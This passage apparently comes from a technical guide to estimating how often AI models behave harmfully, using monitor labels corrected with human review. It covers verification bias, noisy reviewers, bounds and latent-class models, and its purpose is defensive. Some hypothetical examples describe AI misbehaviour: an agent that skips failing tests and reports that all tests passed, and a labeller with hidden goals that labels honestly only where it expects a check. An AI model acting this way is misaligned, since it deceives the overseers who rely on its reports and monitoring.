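| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Random guessing produces few false findings because it hides nearly every difference, so a low rate of false findings isn't enough to show that labels are good. High accuracy isn't enough either, since on one task, labels with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

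Some of the wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound, since a tiny change can push a borderline result across the threshold for significance. False findings were most common in these cases, at close to 70%. The models are also well behind current ones, so the 31% is probably out of date. But better agreement with people may not solve the problem. For ratings on a scale, Arawjo found that uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when agreement was high, at a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.8 to 0.9. This is probably because a judge's remaining bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when its random error is small.

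Baumann and colleagues then tested remedies that use some human labels. Mixing human and model labels without a correction still gave false findings in 30% to 38% of cases. Using only 100 human labels, with no model labels, reduced the rate to about 10%. DSL also reduced false findings, and a related method called confidence-driven inference reduced them to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the rate of missed differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with uncorrected mixing.

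This trade-off arises because there are far more model labels than human labels. If the labeller marks 100,000 transcripts from each of the two models with true rates of 6% and 5%, the raw labels would almost certainly show a significant difference in the wrong direction, hiding the uncertainty about the true difference. With 500 human labels per model, PPI++ is right on average, but its standard error is about 1.04 points, so it would detect the true 1-point difference in only about one study in six.

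Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 4,200 human labels per model with PPI++ and 8,200 without the model labels, so this labeller is worth using. Baumann and colleagues, however, found that 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average (about 20%) than any of the corrections did.

In theory, a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as the human labels alone in large samples. But DSL doesn't adjust how much weight the model labels get, and weights estimated from a small sample can be poor. Baumann's average also includes tasks on which the model labels were bad. Arawjo's simulations were more favourable, with corrected tests comparing three groups detecting real differences about 9 percentage points more often, on average, than tests on the human labels alone.

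### What a developer should measure and report

These results suggest that a developer should measure the labeller's error rates separately for each monitored model, report J with its interval for each, and compare any corrected estimate with the estimate from the human labels alone.

Separate measurement also needs to cover the subjects and settings where the developer will use the labels, because the same judge did well in maths and badly in biology. Fiedler recommends reporting the gap in J between models as well. If the gap is clearly different from zero, the models shouldn't share error rates, but the maths results show that sharing can be unsafe even when the gap is small. Reports should give sensitivity and specificity alongside J, because two models can have the same J but different error rates.

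The interval for J matters most when there are few harmful outputs. If the labeller catches three of the five harmful transcripts in a subsample, its sensitivity could plausibly be from about 15% to 95%. When J is low or very uncertain, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

If the PPI++ interval is no narrower than the human-only one, the developer can drop the model labels. If the two estimates are far apart, the labeller must have flagged a very different share of the subsample than of the pool. That can happen by chance, but it may also mean the subsample wasn't random.

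The developer should choose a labeller and its prompt before seeing the results, using human-labelled items that are not part of the correction. Arawjo warns that tuning a labeller on the items used in the correction makes its errors look smaller than they are. Baumann and colleagues found that, for 94% of the hypotheses where the gold labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. A developer who tried several labellers and kept the one that made a new model look safest could unintentionally produce a false finding in the same way.

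## Setting bounds when human labels are few, selective or wrong

The corrections are reliable when people label a random sample correctly and the sample contains enough harmful transcripts. Developers who monitor rare behaviour often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, but they may still be able to bound the true rate, or how much a labeller or monitor misses.

### When reviewers find no missed cases

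In the running example, the labeller flagged 159 of 10,000 transcripts. Reviewers could check all 159 and would find 60 harmful ones. The labeller's recall also depends on how many of the 9,841 unflagged transcripts are harmful. There are 40, so a random sample of 500 unflagged transcripts would contain about two harmful ones on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none.

Even if none of the 500 sampled transcripts is harmful, the labeller may still have missed some cases. If a share p of the unflagged transcripts is harmful, the chance that 500 random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)^500. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.6%, so 0.6% is the 95% upper limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of 3, a shortcut that drug-safety researchers use to estimate this limit. If none of n patients has a particular side effect,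 the upper limit for its rate is about 3/n. Here the limit is 3/500 of the 9,841 unflagged transcripts, or about 59 missed cases. Since the labeller caught 60, its recall could be as low as about 50%.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, so as many as 91 cases could have been missed and recall could be as low as 40%.

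Proving that recall is high takes far more labels. To show that recall is at least 90% in a much larger pool with the same proportions, people would have to check about 4,400 unflagged transcripts and find no missed cases. If they found one, they would have to check about 7,000 in total.

Correcting a measured rate for false positives also takes a lot of human labeling. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses model labels to estimate how often its users see rule-breaking content. They find that rare categories need many human-checked negatives, because even a small error in estimating the false positive rate can shift the corrected rate by more than the rate itself.

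For a fixed number of labels, checking about 20 harmless transcripts for every harmful one gives the most precise estimate. Even at that ratio, reducing the standard error contributed by the false positive rate to 0.1 percentage points would mean checking about 28,000 harmless transcripts. Pinterest reports the uncorrected rate until false positives become a significant problem, roughly when the false positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the false positive rate is nearly two-thirds of the measured rate.

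### Sampling by risk score

Most labels in a simple random sample go to obviously harmless transcripts. Pinterest instead samples each item with a probability that rises with its number of views and with a risk score from an existing safety model. A small constant keeps every probability above zero. The estimate then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its probability, so the score affects which items the system examines but not what counts as a violation. Over a year, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

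Relying too heavily on the score when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, sampling by the score narrowed the confidence intervals by 46%. Sampling by the score's fourth power raised the share of violations in the sample to a fifth, but the intervals were 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the score less accurate, the estimate stayed unbiased but its intervals widened by up to 63%.

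A risk score from a model related to the labeller may miss the same cases as the labeller. Suppose reviewers check 250 of the 841 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and 250 of the other 9,000 unflagged transcripts. If the high-scoring group contains 30 of the 40 missed cases, the estimated number of missed cases has a standard error of about 20, compared with 27 for a simple random sample of 500. If the score is unrelated to which cases the labeller missed, the standard error is about 36. A simple random sample would then have been better, so it is safer to base the score on something unlike the labeller, such as user reports or another company's model.

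*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives up unbiasedness to use fewer human labels when estimating how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. The method draws 20 random subsets, picks the one where the judge's correlation with other models is closest to that on the full dataset, and has people label only that subset. This reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection. But the method uses other models' labels to decide which subset is representative, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that all the models share.

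### When people check only what the monitor flags

Many developers send flagged transcripts to reviewers and never look at the rest. Every harmful transcript that the reviewers find is then one that the monitor caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in patients with a positive test. The bias is easy to overlook, and *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

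Checking a few negatives isn't enough if the analysis ignores how few they are. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some then have a biopsy:

| | People scanned | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated number with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
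| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, takes the cancer rate among biopsied people with each scan result and applies it to everyone with that result. This gives 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the estimated sensitivity falls to 67/117, or 57%. The correction also raises the estimated specificity from 58% to 91%. In a real study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the same method lowered estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

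The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, having a biopsy is unrelated to having cancer. The equivalent assumption often fails for monitors. Suppose reviewers read 100 unflagged transcripts because users complained about them, and find that 10 are harmful. If the developer applied that 10% rate to all 9,841 unflagged transcripts in the running example, they would estimate 984 missed cases and a recall of 6%, when the true recall is 60%. The developer should count the 10 cases without extrapolating from them, and draw a random sample from the other 9,741 transcripts to estimate how many of those are harmful.

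Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, likewise recommend verifying a random share of people with negative results. In their own study of prostate cancer screening, only one of the 221 men who were negative on all three tests had a biopsy, which he was given because software had spotted a lesion. The correction for verification bias had to infer the status of the other 220 from his result, and it barely changed the tests' estimated sensitivity.

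Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on a handful of cases. The 40 biopsies after normal scans found two cancers, which gave a corrected sensitivity of 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the confirming test, mostly those with high test scores. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of about 100 people who all had the confirming test would have been as precise.

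### When the human labels are wrong

A correction replaces the labeller's errors with those of the reviewers. If reviewers in the running example missed 10% of harmful transcripts and wrongly marked 1% of harmless ones as harmful, the corrected rate would settle at 1.9% with enough labels. That is nearly twice the true rate, and the confidence interval would narrow around the wrong number. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent of the labeller's, the labeller's sensitivity would appear to be 29% instead of 60%, because more than half of the "harmful" gold labels would be wrong.

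Having several people review each item removes some random mistakes. At Pinterest, the majority label of three reviewers had an F1 about three points higher than a single reviewer's, measured against expert labels. Adding reviewers doesn't remove mistakes that they share, for example because an item is hard for everyone.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, measured the effect of labelling errors in simulations of 50,000 items with a true regression coefficient of 1. Two reviewers labelled a random tenth of the items, and an expert gave a final label to between a tenth and a quarter of those. Estimates of the coefficient that treated the reviewers' labels as correct were too low by at least 0.41, and their 95% intervals never contained the true value. Taking a majority vote didn't help. Estimates of the overall rate of positives were off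 by less than one percentage point, because about 43% of items were positive and the reviewers' false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled. These errors would not cancel if the true rate were 1%.

They solve this by applying the correction from Egami and colleagues twice. They use the expert labels to correct the reviewers' labels, then use the corrected reviewers' labels to correct the model's. As before, they divide the error found in each label by that item's chance of review at each step.

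Suppose the model and both reviewers consider a harmful transcript harmless, so its predicted expert label is 0. The transcript has a 1 in 10 chance of human review and then a 1 in 4 chance of expert review. If the expert sees it, its corrected human label is 1/(1/4) = 4, and its final label is 4/(1/10) = 40. The chance of this is 1 in 40, so the average final label is 1, which is the true label.

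With this method, the intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. Its typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than that of a correction using only the expert labels, but almost no smaller when the reviewers' labels were very noisy. The expert may review disagreements more often than agreements, but every reviewed item must have some chance of reaching the expert. Otherwise, nobody will discover mistakes that both reviewers make.

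The expert's labels must also be correct. When Chew and Williams made the expert err on about 5% of items, and more often on some kinds of items than others, coverage fell from 94% to 78%.

### When reviewers see the model's label first

Reviewers who see the model's label tend to accept it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Model suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Scoring models against these assisted labels instead of unassisted ones raised F1 for some categories by as much as 0.56.

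This defeats the purpose of a validation subsample. If reviewers in the running example accepted half of the labeller's mistakes, its sensitivity would appear to be 85% instead of 60%, and the corrected rate would be 1.3% instead of 1.0%. The remaining bias would come from the labeller, even though a person had approved every gold label.

Reviewers should therefore record their own judgement before seeing the model's output. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this, and an expert then reviewed the items on which they and the model disagreed. The comparison was useful because the model had sometimes found examples that people had overlooked. To estimate error rates, the expert would also need to review a random sample of the items on which the model and the annotators agreed.

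### Behaviour without an agreed label

More careful review can't settle every disagreement. Suppose an agent skips two failing tests and reports that all tests passed. One reviewer calls this deception because the report is false. Another wants evidence that the agent knew it was false, and a third thinks the agent was merely careless. Asking a hundred more reviewers would show how common each view is, but not which is right.

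Chew and Williams deal with this by defining the truth as the label their expert procedure would assign. The corrected estimate then describes how often behaviour meets the procedure's definition of deception, and readers must decide whether they accept that definition.

In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) instead estimate a separate average for each group of annotators. They used online comments that people had rated for offensiveness, and the ratings differed markedly between age groups. Intervals based only on GPT-5.2's ratings contained an age group's average 12% to 53% of the time, depending on the prompt. Correcting them with human ratings from that group raised this to 95%.

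A developer could apply the same approach to definitions of deception instead of age groups. One definition might count every false report, while another might also require signs in the model's reasoning that it knew the report was false. Reviewers would label a random sample under each definition. If the rates were 3% and 0.5%, a claim that a new model deceives less would mean little unless the developer stated which definition it used.

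### Bounds from assumed error rates

When no gold labels are available, a developer can still work out which true rates are compatible with plausible error rates. To do so, the developer puts those error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula, whose divisor, J, equals sensitivity minus the false positive rate. As long as the measured rate is below the sensitivity, raising either the sensitivity or the false positive rate lowers the result. The lowest possible prevalence therefore comes from the highest plausible sensitivity and false positive rate, and the highest from the lowest values of both. Suppose the measured rate is 1.59%, sensitivity is between 40% and 80%, and the false positive rate is between 0.5% and 1.2%:

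- lowest prevalence: (1.59 − 1.2) / (80 − 1.2) = 0.5%
- highest prevalence: (1.59 − 0.5) / (40 − 0.5) = 2.8%

More model labels won't narrow this range, because it comes from not knowing the labeller's error rates. Knowing the false positive rate more precisely would narrow it most. If we knew the sensitivity was 60%, the range would still be 0.7% to 1.8%, but if we knew the false positive rate was 1%, it would be 0.7% to 1.5%. If the false positive rate could be as high as 1.59%, the labels would be consistent with the model having done nothing harmful.

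*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that such bounds have a long history in statistics, and takes the ranges from validated confidence limits on the labeller's accuracy. If a developer guesses the ranges instead, the bounds are no more reliable than the guess.

Comparing models requires stronger assumptions. If another model's measured rate is 3% with the same labeller, the same ranges put its true rate between 2.3% and 6.3%. This overlaps with the first model's range, so the second model might not be worse. But if the labeller has the same error rates on both models, the second model's true rate must be 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points higher. That assumption is hard to defend when the labeller is related to either model.

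*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses a few human labels to set the ranges. Its method searches for the prevalence, sensitivity and false positive rate that make all the observed labels most likely, but restricts the last two to 75% credible intervals, ranges that contain each rate with 75% probability given the human labels. If the labeller caught three of five harmful transcripts, for example, the search would cover only sensitivities between about 36% and 78%.

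The limits stop a small sample from producing extreme estimates, but they add some bias. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* reports a mean squared error up to 9% lower than that of rival corrections. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced mean squared error by up to about 30%. Both versions did best when human labels were scarce.

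But a 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time. The paper shows that fixing an error rate at a wrong value causes a bias that doesn't shrink with more data, and that a wrong false positive rate again does the most damage when harm is rare. The method can therefore give a better single estimate from few labels, but it doesn't guarantee that the true rate lies within given bounds.

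### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Latent-class models treat the true label as hidden and try to infer it from several labellers' answers, without gold labels. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known version in 1979. With three labellers, the model has seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Each transcript gets one of eight patterns of yes-or-no labels. The pattern frequencies add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers.

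Those numbers are enough only if the labellers err independently once the true label is fixed. The true label is then the only reason for two labellers, A and B, to agree more often than chance:

covariance of A's and B's labels = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × J of A × J of B

Shared mistakes also raise the covariance, which inflates the model's estimates of accuracy. In the extreme case, three labellers all flag the same 159 transcripts in the running example. Because they agree perfectly, the model estimates that all three are perfect and that 1.59% of transcripts are harmful. But each has a sensitivity of 60%, and 99 of the flagged transcripts are harmless. Labellers from one model family are the most obvious risk, but leading models from different companies also share many of their mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* points out that, without independence, agreement alone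 gives only bounds on the prevalence.

Asking one model several times creates the same problem. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge ten times whether each of 250 answers matched a reference answer. On the easier questions, ten judgements carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The ordinary latent-class model treats the ten judgements as independent. Its 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers excluded the value based on human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and it underestimated the total error rate every time. When a language model repeats itself, its judgements are mostly unanimous, so they look like those of a very accurate judge.

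Zhang and Martinez's alternative, the beta-binomial model, gives each item its own probability of a "yes" judgement, drawn from a distribution that depends on the true label. One extra parameter describes how strongly repeated judgements of an item agree, and estimating it requires at least five judgements per item. On the easier questions, the model's intervals for the prevalence and for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the values from human labels 90% of the time.

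In simulations where repeated judgements had a correlation of 0.9, the method estimated a total error rate of about 6% when the true rate was 25%. Its prevalence estimates were also less accurate when the labeller's J was low. They were off by an average of 33.5 points when J was below 0.2, compared with 2.7 points when J was above 0.8. If J was zero or negative, the model ranked the answers in reverse. At least 24% of the answers in each dataset were correct, so these results don't show how well the method would work for a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time.

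Gold labels for a tenth of the items reduced the average error in prevalence from 12.2 to 2.7 points where J was positive. The researchers chose those items to match the full dataset's mix of correct and incorrect answers, which makes the improvement look larger than it would with a random sample. The gold labels didn't help the model classify the remaining items. A harmful transcript that the labeller passes every time looks like a harmless one, and labels on other transcripts can't be used to distinguish the two.

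### Drawing and renewing the subsample

The developer should draw the validation subsample only after storing the labeller's output. If the subsample is chosen earlier, someone may label those items with a better prompt or correct obvious mistakes in their labels. A labeller with hidden goals could also label honestly only where it expected a check. In the running example, if the labeller made no mistakes on the 500 checked transcripts and its usual mistakes elsewhere, the average error in the subsample would be zero and the corrected rate would stay at 1.59%. Labels stored before the draw can't depend on which items people will check. Waiting also lets the developer sample flagged and unflagged transcripts at different rates.

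The developer also needs a new subsample after using the gold labels to improve the labeller's prompt or to train its next version.

An old subsample can also mislead even when nobody has misused it. Suppose the share of harmful transcripts doubles from 1% to 2%, while users learn to phrase harmful requests more politely and the labeller's sensitivity halves from 60% to 30%. The measured rate is now 1.58%, almost the same as before. Subtracting last month's average error and applying the formula based on last month's error rates both give 1.0%, so neither correction detects the change. A new sample of 500 unflagged transcripts would contain about seven missed cases instead of two, which would usually be enough to reveal the problem.

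The labeller can also change. When Dobi and colleagues compared models on one type of content, recall ranged from 14 points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above it. Switching models, or accepting a provider's update, could therefore change the measured rate even if what users see stays the same. Pinterest keeps the model version fixed where it can, sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, and periodically retests the labeller on new gold labels.

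Pinterest is also suspicious of sudden increases in the measured rate, because false positives inflate the rate of a rare violation. The system relabels the same items, and experts check those that most affect the result. A developer monitoring its own model should examine sudden decreases just as closely, since a labeller that has become more lenient would make the model look safer.
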